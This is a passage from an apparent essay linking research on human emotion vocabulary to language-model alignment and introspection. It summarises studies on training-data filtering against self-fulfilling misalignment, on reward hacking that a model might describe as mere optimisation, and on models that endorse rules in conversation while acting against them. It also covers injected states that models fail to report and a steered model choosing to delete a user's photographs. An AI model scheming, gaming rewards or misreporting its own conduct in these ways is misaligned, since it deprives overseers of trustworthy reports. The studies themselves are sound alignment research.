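Unhappy students write more about unhappiness, so they have more reason to use these words. When Vine and colleagues adjusted for the essays' emotional tone and for general vocabulary, the correlation with depressive symptoms disappeared (−0.01) and the one with neuroticism fell to 0.08. The finding is weak evidence that emotion words make people depressed, but it also doesn't support the idea that using more of them protects people.

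Students who used a wider range of words for sadness became sadder as they wrote, but not angrier or more worried. Those who used a wider range of words for fear became more worried, and those who used a wider range for anger became angrier. The effects were small, with correlations of about 0.1, but they remained after adjusting for the students' mood at the start and the tone of the essay. The words may have strengthened the moods, or students whose mood was already worsening may have used a wider range of words for it. Vine and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data.

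Someone can have a rich vocabulary in this sense and still have low granularity. A person who writes that he is sad, hopeless and miserable has used three words, but he may apply all three to every bad day. Simply Psychology's *Emotion vocabulary, emotion differentiation, and depression among adolescents* describes research which also suggests that vocabulary and granularity are distinct and have different implications for mental health. So Vine and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the advice to collect emotion words, but they don't contradict the link between granularity and less harmful behaviour.

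### Naming a feeling can help or get in the way

Experiments give better evidence about cause. Many of them test affect labelling, or putting a present feeling into words. *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies* (Nook, Satpute and Ochsner, 2021) summarises this work. Experimenters typically show people an unpleasant picture with a label, such as "sadness" for a frowning face or "cockroach" for an insect. In many studies the labels reduced distress, both in people's own ratings and in measurements of their bodies and brains, but other studies found no such effect. Labels like "cockroach" name what is in the picture rather than a feeling, so some of this evidence is only indirectly about naming emotions.

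Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske (2012) tested labelling feelings during exposure therapy, in which people with a phobia face the thing they fear. They asked one group of spider-phobic people to describe their negative feelings and worries about a spider in front of them. Other groups thought about the spider differently, distracted themselves or simply faced it. According to Matt and colleagues, labelling reduced skin conductance more than the other three approaches. A week later, the people who had labelled their feelings avoided the spider less than those who had distracted themselves.

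Descriptions of the results differ somewhat. *The impact of affect labelling on responses to aversive flying-cues* reports a broader advantage for labelling. After a week, the labelling group had kept more of its reduction in anxiety than the groups that used distraction or reinterpretation.

The experiment is good evidence that describing a fear can help reduce it. But the participants already knew they were afraid of spiders, so the labels can't have worked by revealing an unnoticed fear. They may have worked partly by keeping people's attention on the spider. *Affect labeling* also points out that most studies of labelling have used very distressing situations, so it is unclear how far such results extend to mild feelings.

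Nook and colleagues tested whether naming a feeling makes it easier to regulate afterwards. Eighty people viewed 24 unpleasant photographs, rated how each one made them feel, and then viewed them all again. The second time, the researchers gave each group of 20 a different task:

- One group simply looked at the photographs, and their feelings hardly changed.
- Another said aloud the main emotion they felt, and their feelings hardly changed either.
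- A third imagined a less upsetting story behind each photograph, which reduced unpleasant feeling by 1.66 points on a seven-point scale.
- The last group named their emotion and then imagined a story, which reduced unpleasant feeling by only 0.63 points.

People in the last group had to do both tasks within the same 12 seconds, so they may have run out of time. To fix this, Nook and colleagues separated the tasks in a second experiment with 60 people. Participants either named their emotion or just looked at each photograph for six seconds, then regulated their feelings for another six while it stayed on the screen. Some imagined a different story, while others tried to accept the feeling and let it pass.

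Naming still made both strategies less effective, but the difference was only about a quarter of a point, compared with one point in the first experiment. Lack of time may have caused much of the original effect.

Nook and colleagues suggest that naming an emotion "crystallizes" it. Someone who has just said "disgust" may find it harder to change their view of the photograph. They also suggest that finding a word takes effort, which leaves people less willing to make another effort straight afterwards. Researchers could test between these explanations by asking some participants to name an object in the photograph instead. If that hindered regulation just as much, the emotion word would not be the cause.

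An earlier experiment by Fitzpatrick and colleagues found the opposite in healthy people, who ended up with less negative feeling after hearing recorded stories when they labelled their reactions before regulating them. Labelling did not have this benefit for people with borderline personality disorder, who might have needed it more. Fitzpatrick and colleagues provided a list of labels, whereas Nook and colleagues' participants had to come up with their own, which may take more thought. Fitzpatrick and colleagues' result is also less certain because they used only one trial in each condition.

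The number of words may matter too. Vine and colleagues mention a preliminary experiment suggesting that people who produce too many labels for their feelings during a simulated stressful event become worse at solving problems and regulating their emotions.

Nook and colleagues took all their measurements within seconds of participants naming their feelings, so their experiments don't test longer-term effects. They point out that naming might fix a feeling in place at first but help people understand it over a longer period. For example, a man who works out on Monday that he felt ashamed in a meeting, not angry, may handle a similar meeting better on Friday.

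### Teaching people to tell emotions apart

If granularity improves self-control, teaching it should help. Vedernikova and colleagues recruited 120 people online and randomly assigned half of them to learn about 12 emotions over five days. This group read about each emotion and the situations that cause it, looked at pictures, and thought about what might make them feel it. On the last day they compared similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety. The control group had equivalent lessons about countries and continents.

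Before and after the lessons, everyone read 20 short scenarios and rated how strongly they would feel each of the 12 emotions. Granularity for negative emotions rose after the emotion lessons and stayed the same after the geography lessons. Vedernikova and colleagues report transformed scores. Converted back, the rise corresponds to a drop in the intraclass correlation from roughly 0.88 to 0.82 in the emotion group, while the geography group ended near 0.89. A month later, the emotion group had kept only part of the gain. The lessons had no clear effect on granularity for positive emotions.

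This experiment is well controlled, but its test closely resembles the lessons. The test used the same 12 emotions that participants had just studied, and asked about imagined events. Someone who has read that guilt concerns an action and shame concerns the whole self can rate them differently in a story about a broken promise, yet still confuse them after breaking a promise of their own. The published results include no test of self-control. Vedernikova and colleagues also measured well-being, but describe those results as very inconsistent. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed to the inconsistency, since about a third of the participants completed the follow-up in March 2020.

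Matt and colleagues tested a shorter course in daily life. They randomly assigned students to study either 15 emotion words or words for household items such as "refrigerator" and "stove". The emotion lessons explained what each emotion is for, how it feels in the body and how people tend to respond. Students also wrote about a related personal memory and took quizzes on two days.

Among the 104 students with usable ratings, granularity in the week after the lessons averaged 0.49 for those who had studied emotion words and 0.42 for the others, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Distress did not differ significantly between the groups either one week or two months later. The sample was too small to rule out a small benefit. In an exploratory analysis, students who engaged more with the emotion lessons gained more granularity and were less distressed a week later, but they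 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Nobody in either group made a mistake on the first day's quiz. The students had just read the definitions, but most of them surely already knew what fear and anger were. Both training studies therefore tested whether people can refine concepts they have. They provide little evidence about what would happen if someone like Levy's bereaved Tahitian acquired a concept he lacked.

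People's emotional granularity can also increase without lessons. *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment* reports a rise over two weeks in which participants repeatedly rated their emotions. Since they weren't taught anything, practice or closer attention is a more likely cause than a larger vocabulary. Asking a language model to rate a state can also change that state, as a later section explains. Repeated reporting doesn't always increase granularity, though. Matt and colleagues' control group also reported emotions for two weeks, and its granularity went from 0.45 to 0.42.

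Attention may also explain the results of an eight-week mindfulness course that Matt and colleagues describe. Participants' emotional granularity increased and was still higher four months later. But the study had no control group, and the increase was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for average negative emotion.

Some larger programmes do improve behaviour. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches patients to name their emotions and understand what they are for, reduces self-destructive behaviour in adults. Matt and colleagues also cite school programmes that teach emotion words and reduce behavioural problems. But these programmes teach much more than words. Researchers would need to compare a full programme with the same programme minus the emotion words to find out how much the words contribute.

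### Why better self-control would not reveal an unnoticed feeling

The evidence that words directly affect self-control is weak. Describing a fear while facing it can reduce its bodily signs, but naming a feeling just before trying to change it can make it harder to change. Training can change how people rate emotions in imagined scenes, but neither training study shows that this improves self-control. The correlation between granularity and harmful behaviour is probably real, but it is small and may come largely from differences in mood.

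Even if a large trial showed that learning precise emotion words improves self-control, it would not show that people had failed to notice their feelings before. Someone who learns to tell a migraine from a tension headache may choose a better treatment, but he already knew his head hurt. Similarly, a woman who learns to tell guilt from exhaustion may respond better to a feeling that had bothered her all evening. Her improvement would support the misnaming or ease version of the claim, but not the blindness version.

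The improvement might come from greater confidence rather than from identifying emotions better. In Matt and colleagues' study, students who became more confident about handling their emotions were less distressed two months later, whichever words they had studied. A person who feels more capable may try harder to calm down.

The usual measure of granularity also can't detect the kind of person the blindness version describes. Someone who never noticed a bad feeling would presumably rate every negative emotion at zero every time, so *B* and *E* would both be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. Matt and colleagues had to leave out nine participants whose ratings varied too little to give a score. They reasonably suspected inaccurate reporting or measurement error, but if any of those participants were unaware of their feelings, the study could not have shown it.

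A person can get a low granularity score only if the feelings they report change. Anna scores 0, but her ratings go up after the quarrel and again after the break-up. She notices each time that she feels worse, even if she can't say whether she is angry, sad or anxious.

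## The argument applied to language models trained without accounts of AI misbehaviour

Developers have a reason to keep accounts of AI misbehaviour out of a model's training text. Novels, films and safety research describe many AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. A model learns to predict this text, and its developers later tell it that it is an AI, so it might behave like the AI systems in the text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means a tendency to act against what developers and users intend.

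Filtering accounts of AI misbehaviour out of the training data might make a model misbehave less often, but also make it worse at reporting misbehaviour when it occurs. Work on hypocognition suggests that people who lack a concept for a feeling misidentify it, and a model trained without these accounts might likewise misidentify its own misbehaviour.

### Training models with and without text about AI

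*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) reports the first controlled test of self-fulfilling misalignment. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on another 50 billion in a stage called midtraining.

The filter used a long list of search terms. It removed any document containing a term such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "Skynet", the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. It also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "manipulates". The researchers had labelled 230 documents by hand as showing misaligned AI or something close to it, and they designed the list to catch all of them while removing less than 10% of the text. The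 filter removed 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the midtraining text.

The filter was crude. One document it removed is mostly an advertisement for a course on networking, followed by a remark about genocidal conflict with another intelligent species. But it kept stories of human fraud, lying and cheating unless something else in them triggered it.

Other models were trained on all the original text plus synthetic documents written by language models. In these documents, an AI system faces a difficult choice and behaves either well or badly.

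Tice and colleagues then gave every model 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios from the articles and podcasts, so the textbook questions test whether the documents' effect extends to other scenarios.

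The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The figures after post-training are for models given the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

| Training text | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
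| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4 | 4 | 11 | 9 |

Filtering helped, but adding documents about well-behaved AI helped far more, even with nothing removed.

The unfiltered model's misalignment rate of 45% is close to the 50% that guessing would give. This model also had the strongest bias towards answering "A" or "B" regardless of content. Tice and colleagues presented each question in both orders, so such a bias pulls the misalignment rate towards 50%. Part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may therefore come from how they handle multiple-choice questions. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, at about $35,000 each, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

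The strangest result, in the third row, is that the model trained with extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the filtered model did. This happened only when the documents were included throughout training. When the researchers added them only near the end, the rate of misaligned choices after post-training was about 47%. The researchers have no clear explanation.

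An early online announcement of the study gave different rates, partly because the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI was also trained on filtered data. The researchers also claimed in the announcement that further training on harmless material, such as coding problems, made some models return to the misalignment they had shown before post-training. They withdrew that claim after a longer run showed no such return.

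### What the study did not measure

Nobody asked the filtered models to recognise or report their own misaligned behaviour. In the closest scenario, the model is told it has noticed that it stays helpful even when users seem to be heading for harm, and it answers a multiple-choice question about whether to tell its developers. The question already describes the pattern, so the model doesn't have to notice it.

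There is one hint that filtering damaged the model's concept of an AI system. On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, and its answers were closer to random. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had a poor understanding of how an "AI system" should behave. It scored almost as well as the unfiltered model on general ability tests (an average of 48% after post-training, against 49%), so it wasn't simply worse at everything. Still, a model could lack this understanding and be able to recognise its own cheating.

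### The argument from human concept gaps

Nobody appears to have published the full argument that filtering would hide a model's misbehaviour from the model itself. A reconstruction from the human cases might go like this:

1. Training can give a model a misaligned tendency even if the model has never trained on text about AI systems with that tendency.
2. To recognise the tendency in itself, the model needs a category that fits it.
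3. Filtering removes that category.
4. So a filtered model could act on the tendency and describe it as something else, or not mention it at all.

Premise 1 is well supported. A model can find a flaw in a scoring system without having read stories about rogue AI. Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their models (trained them further on a small set of examples) on dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All of the models, including the filtered one, then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Asked about gender roles, the filtered model fine-tuned on bad medical advice answered that men should hold most decision-making power, a view it could have learned from human text alone.

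Premise 2 is only as strong as the research on people it comes from. It requires the misnaming version of the claim, not the blindness version. The face-sorting study of dementia patients weakly supports the misnaming version.

The obvious objection to premise 3 is that a filtered model has still trained on plenty of text about students who cheat. A defender of the argument could reply that the human category fits badly. People usually take cheating to involve knowing the rules and intending to evade them. Suppose a model writes a program that returns a stored answer to a test, because such programs scored well in training. If nothing in the model's activity corresponds to an intention to deceive, "cheating" may be a poor match and "optimisation" a much better one. The model would then report that it had found an efficient solution, and that label, like the bereaved Tahitian's "sick", would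 give nobody a reason to look further.

### The nearest published worries

The closest public version of this argument is probably an exchange in the online comments on the study. A commenter guessed that filtering out text about AI would make models more aligned at first but have "second-order misalignment effects". The filter removes most of the information about which AI actions people consider good or bad. A model with no information about reward hacking would probably try it less often during training. But if the model found a hack anyway and training reinforced it, the commenter expected the model to be more likely to become misaligned as a result and less likely to correct itself.

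Self-correction seems to require some recognition of what one is doing, so this is close to premises 2 and 3. The commenter didn't discuss what the model would tell anyone.

One of the study's authors replied that the team did not expect to recommend filtering. The author expected filtering to greatly damage models' understanding of AI, making them worse at helping with alignment research and at advising policymakers and the public about the risks. A model that understands less about AI in general would presumably understand less about itself, but the author did not say so, and neither side had evidence.

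An early proposal for filtering training data would have removed text about how models work internally, partly to prevent self-awareness, and text about methods for detecting misaligned systems. The hope was that a model with less information about itself and its overseers would be safer. If the reconstructed argument is right, removing this text would also make the model's self-reports less useful.

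A later experiment gives the commenter some indirect support. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, the second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like the original ones, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were small. On more realistic conversations, both models trained on the extra documents did at least as well as the one without them. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did best on one test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding problems that encourage cheating, the three did not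 differ significantly on average.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. If so, removing such text could do harm. But OpenAI doesn't claim to have a good explanation. It also added the documents to a model that already had the concept of AI misbehaviour, so the experiment can't show what happens to a model that lacks the concept.

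### Describing the act without the category

A model that has never encountered the term "reward hacking" could still write, "I couldn't make the program fast enough, so I copied the expected answer out of the test." An engineer who read that would know what had happened. This is an objection to premise 2, because an overseer needs an accurate description and can supply the category. The Hadza interviews illustrate the same point about people and emotion words.

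There is some evidence that models can describe their tendencies as well as their acts. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) is about versions of GPT-4.1 that became harmful after fine-tuning. Their average harmfulness score rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after fine-tuning on trivia and to 0.39 after fine-tuning on code, and their self-assessments shifted along with their behaviour. But these models had trained on unfiltered text, so they may have relied on the category that a filter would remove.

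The reply works best for a single act that leaves a trace, such as a copied answer. A tendency is a pattern across many episodes. Suppose a model works carefully when its instructions look like a test and carelessly when they don't. It could describe each episode accurately without ever describing the pattern. To report the pattern, the model would have to group the episodes together, which a category would help it do.

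A model also has to choose what to mention. A full account of a programming task might run to hundreds of steps, and copying an answer is one of them. Someone with the concept of cheating knows that this step matters more than the choice of variable names. A filtered model would have to infer this from what it had learned about human cheating, which might well be enough. Even having the concept doesn't guarantee a good report, as Ozer and Nti found.

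### Giving the concept back

A filtered model can also meet the missing concept later. This attacks premise 3, or at least the assumption that the category stays missing.

A model pretrained without accounts of AI misbehaviour would probably pick up some of the missing concepts later, even if nobody planned it. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with over two million example conversations. About 302,000 of these came from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT, and others dealt with safety. The filtered model was therefore trained on a good deal of material from AI assistants during post-training. A tester could go further by putting a definition of reward hacking in the prompt and asking the model whether anything it had just done fitted that definition.

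Studies of other topics suggest that filtering weakens knowledge without erasing it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training text. This cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of that knowledge by 33%.

However, models can be slow to relearn what a filter does remove. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models trained on data filtered to remove text on dangerous biology. After the researchers fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, the models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline.

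This casts some doubt on the reply, but probably not much. Dangerous biology is a large body of facts, whereas reward hacking can be explained in a paragraph, and a model that already has the concept of cheating can build on that. A more serious limit is that testers can define only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. If training produces a tendency that nobody has named, no prompt will define it, though an unfiltered model would also lack the category.

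Some models have a much cleaner gap in their training data than Tice and colleagues' filter produced. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. That text can contain *Frankenstein* but nothing about language models. Telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after a certain date doesn't have the same effect, because its later knowledge still affects its answers. Talkie was also post-trained for conversation, so people can ask it about itself, though that stage may have introduced some modern ideas.

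Tice and colleagues have released their models, so someone could test both replies fairly directly by fine-tuning the filtered and unfiltered models on the same bad medical advice, then asking each model to assess its own answers and the same answers from another model. If the filtered model did worse on both, it would seem to lack the category. If it did worse only on its own answers, the problem would look more like alexithymia. In that case a definition might not help, which someone could check by repeating the questions with a definition in the prompt. The main difficulty is that models of this size may be too weak to assess anything reliably.

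### Having less to report

Filtering might also leave a model with fewer bad tendencies, which would affect how much the conclusion matters. It wouldn't refute premise 1, which is only that such tendencies *can* arise.

An overseer wants to keep unreported misbehaviour low. Its rate is how often a model misbehaves multiplied by the share of that misbehaviour it fails to report. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 41% for the unfiltered model and 31% for the filtered one. Suppose the unfiltered model fails to report half of its misbehaviour, so that unreported misbehaviour occurs in about 20% of all cases. The filtered model would do worse only if it failed to report more than about 65% of its own. Filtering could therefore make reports noticeably worse and still reduce unreported misbehaviour.

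The calculation treats choices in written scenarios as rates of real misbehaviour, but Ozer and Nti's results show that the two can differ widely. OpenAI's results also suggest that effects of this kind fade in realistic tasks. If they do, a filtered model would have about as much misbehaviour to report as any other model.

A developer may not have to make this trade-off. After post-training, models trained with documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 12% of the time if the rest of their training text was unfiltered and 11% if it was filtered. Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering adds too little to justify the effort. Many of their documents also describe an AI system that considers a misaligned action and decides against it, so a model trained on them would learn what the misaligned action looks like.

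This alternative risks a different kind of false report. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in an invented setting where a model chooses crews for trading voyages. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules instead of chasing profit. The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, and that model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

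In conversation, the two models were hard to tell apart. Both knew the charter and endorsed it at roughly equal rates. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a different model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose profit. Evidently, documents about good behaviour can teach a model how to talk about its motives without determining how it acts, and a few later examples can then change its behaviour while leaving how it describes itself much the same.

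## Whether language models that have the words report their internal states

Current language models have learned from text with many descriptions of pain, fear and shouting. If a model fails to report a state of this kind, the reason can't be that it lacks the concept. Experiments on these models can therefore test whether having the concept is enough to report the state.

### Concept injection step by step

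Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who wrote *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, designed the experiment that most later work builds on. One of his examples used the concept of text in capital letters:

1. He gave Claude Opus 4.1 a prompt in capitals and a control prompt, recorded its internal activity on each, and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction that stands for capitals.
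2. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activity, and that they would do so on some trials but not others.
3. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
4. From just before the trial began until the end of the answer, he added the direction to the model's activity, about two thirds of the way through its layers.

Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything about shouting, so it could not have worked this out by rereading its own words. When Lindsey injected nothing, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

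Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and only at the best layer and strength. Other models did worse. Even the successful answers may contain invented details. In one, Opus 4.1 also called the thought "overly intense", which the experiment cannot confirm.

Lindsey counts an answer as introspective only if it meets four conditions. Like Comșa and Shanahan, he requires the answer to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The state must also influence the answer internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also have registered the state as its own before or while describing it.

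The last condition excludes cases that only look like introspection. Suppose an experimenter pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the push. Its answer would be correct, but it would not have recognised anything about itself. Asking first *whether* the model detects a thought makes this less likely, because pushing it towards "love" does not also push it towards "yes". But this evidence is indirect, and Lindsey acknowledges that he did not demonstrate the condition directly.

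In another of his experiments, the model's claims about its intentions also depended on its earlier internal activity. He inserted the word "bread" at the start of one of Opus 4.1's answers, where it made no sense. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When he also added a direction representing "bread" to the model's activity before that point, it called the word intentional. An experimenter could therefore use the same process to make the model claim an intention it never had.

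### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither did so in control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Both were much worse at naming the concept, with Qwen correct in at most 14% of coherent answers and Llama in at most 13%. These figures average over several injection strengths, so they aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%.

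"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple", compared with 21% for Llama. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts that Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their errors should have resembled it. Instead, they seem to have detected that something was unusual and then produced a word they were already likely to produce. When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%.

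This raises a doubt about the correct guesses too. Steering a model towards "volcano" makes it more likely to write about volcanoes, so it might name the concept for that reason alone. Three further results support this explanation:

- When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before the model began to answer, it named the right concept far less often.
- Correct guesses came later in the answer than wrong ones, as if steering needed time to overcome the default word.
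- When they replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the injected concept, such as "Bread", correct naming rose more than detection did at every layer. At one layer, Qwen's correct naming went from 6% to 24%.

The detection figures also need some care, because steering can make a model agree to plainly false claims. At one layer and strength where its introspective reports looked most convincing, Qwen claimed in 29% of answers to feel as though it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes 16% of the time. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so some of the detection seems real. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

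Evidence also suggests that the models register more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which a model denied detecting anything, and used its activity at each layer to estimate the ratio of its support for "yes" to its support for "no". In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials. It fell again in the late layers, and the model answered "no".

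### Why "apple" differs from "sick"

Levy's bereaved man noticed a change and, on Levy's reading, gave it the wrong name. Qwen also gives the wrong name when it detects an injected "volcano" concept and reports an apple. On the surface, both cases fit the misnaming version of the claim.

But the man's word "sick" conveyed something about his state, because grief and illness feel alike in some ways. Qwen's "apple" conveys nothing about volcanoes, so the useful part of its answer is the claim that something is unusual, which is closer to the Tahitians' "strange".

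Qwen misnames the injected thought even though it has both the word "volcano" and the concept, so a wrong name is not, by itself, evidence of a missing concept. This weakens the usual inference from Levy's fieldwork, because a man who calls his grief "illness" might have a concept of grief and fail to apply it to himself.

### Cues in the prompt and general oddness

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that models may pass such tests without examining their own states. One of their two criticisms is about cues in the prompt.

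Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences with labels computed from its own activity and asked it to label new ones. The sentences described acts such as telling a crying baby "I hated her", and the labels largely followed whether the act was wrong. Success might mean that the model can read its activity, or only that it can judge the acts. Singh and colleagues separated these explanations by shuffling the moral labels before computing a new direction from the model's activity. The new labels still depended on the activity but no longer on right and wrong, and the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the most common label.

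Concept injection doesn't have this problem, because the prompt is identical with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues object that the model may be detecting oddness of any kind. To test this, they added trials in which they left the model's internal activity unchanged and wrote an odd prompt, such as one telling the model that it was obsessed with a topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often classified these trials as tampering with their thoughts. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

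So these models can't identify the source of the oddness. That is a serious failure if introspection means a dedicated process for monitoring one's own states, as Singh and colleagues think it should. It matters less to whether a model detects a state at all, since a person can notice feeling strange without knowing whether the cause is spoiled food or bad news.

### How a change becomes a report

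In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce such reports. They showed each model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first piece of the answer, so the model had no earlier text of its own to draw on.

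Three models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters found the right word in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. These figures are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some versions of the task. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

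The report depended on two small groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. About 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer helped determine which word it named. Zou and colleagues could make a model answer "none" by resetting its gate heads to the values they had without an injection, even when the router heads still carried the location.

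A model can therefore carry information about a change in its activity and still report nothing. This helps explain why models in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment denied detecting anything even when their middle layers favoured "yes". It doesn't explain how a model identifies an injected concept, because the task only required the model to locate the injection.

The study also partly answers the objection about general oddness. When Zou and colleagues injected random directions of the same length, the models located them less often than chance. If the models noticed any disturbance of that size, they should have located these too. However, a random direction may disturb a model less than a meaningful one of the same length, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

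### Injected pain that models do not report

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) fixed that problem and tested a state with clearer consequences. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in several open models that separates descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of fear, sadness and harmless bodily sensations. Adding this direction makes models choose harmful actions more often. These experiments don't address whether a model feels anything.

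Ferrara tested five configurations: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B, and both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters, that stops them from automatically denying that they have feelings. Each configuration did 120 neutral tasks while he added a direction for pain, sadness or fear, or a random one. He then asked in a new message whether anything had changed, and the model could choose pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. He used three wordings and four strengths. The second strength was close to the one in the original work.

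A model could name the injected state for reasons other than introspection, and each comparison addresses one of them.

| Comparison | What happens | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | Ferrara adds no direction | The model claims a change whenever someone asks |
| Random | He adds a meaningless direction, scaled to disrupt the output as much as the pain direction does | The model notices only the disruption |
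| Text only | The model sees the answer it wrote under the direction, but the direction is gone | The model works out the state from its own words |
| Someone else's text | The direction stays on while the model judges the tone of a neutral passage | The direction makes any question about emotion come out as "pain" |

The text-only comparison is the most important, because the directions changed most of the models' answers. Ferrara compared each report with one the same model gave from the text alone. There were 21,600 such pairs with an injected emotion across all five configurations. In only four of them did the model name the right emotion with the direction present but not from the text alone.

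Llama came closest to reporting pain. In one of its twelve combinations of wording and strength, it named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but it did so in 3 of the 120 from the text alone. In the same combination, it reported some unnamed change in 8 trials where the text alone produced no such report. This is a weak form of the detection without identification that Lederman and Mahowald found. Qwen2.5 32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with an injected direction, and without the adapter it said nothing had changed in answer to every question.

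One possible explanation is that Ferrara asked too late, when the direction was no longer acting on the report. He ran more trials in which the direction stayed on through the question and the answer. At about the original strength, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At the highest strength, Llama named it in 38%. But Llama also named pain in 38% of its judgements of someone else's neutral passage, so the direction was affecting what it wrote about emotion generally.

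Injected sadness and fear had more effect on the self-reports. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the models named the injected emotion more often when describing themselves than when judging the neutral passage. For example, Qwen2.5 7B named fear in 37% of its self-reports and 8% of its judgements at the highest strength. In two other comparisons, the models named the injected emotion less often when describing themselves.

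### The state is still there

Ferrara tested whether the injected state had faded before the models answered, which would explain why they didn't report it. Linear probes trained on the models' activity just before the answer distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when the models had only the altered text.

To test whether the models could use this information, Ferrara trained a small adapter to report the injected state. The text was the same in every condition, so the models could identify the state only from their internal activity. After training on 80 tasks, they reported it correctly on all 40 new ones. Before training, they never named an emotion in the same test. The models can therefore use the information in their answers, though the training may have created that ability.

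The injected state also affected what the models chose. Ferrara offered them one button described as deleting the user's photographs and another that turned on a desk lamp. Qwen2.5 32B, without the adapter, chose to delete the photographs at these rates:

- 80% with the pain direction
- 29% with the sadness direction
- 23% with a random direction
- 3% with the fear direction
- 0% with nothing added

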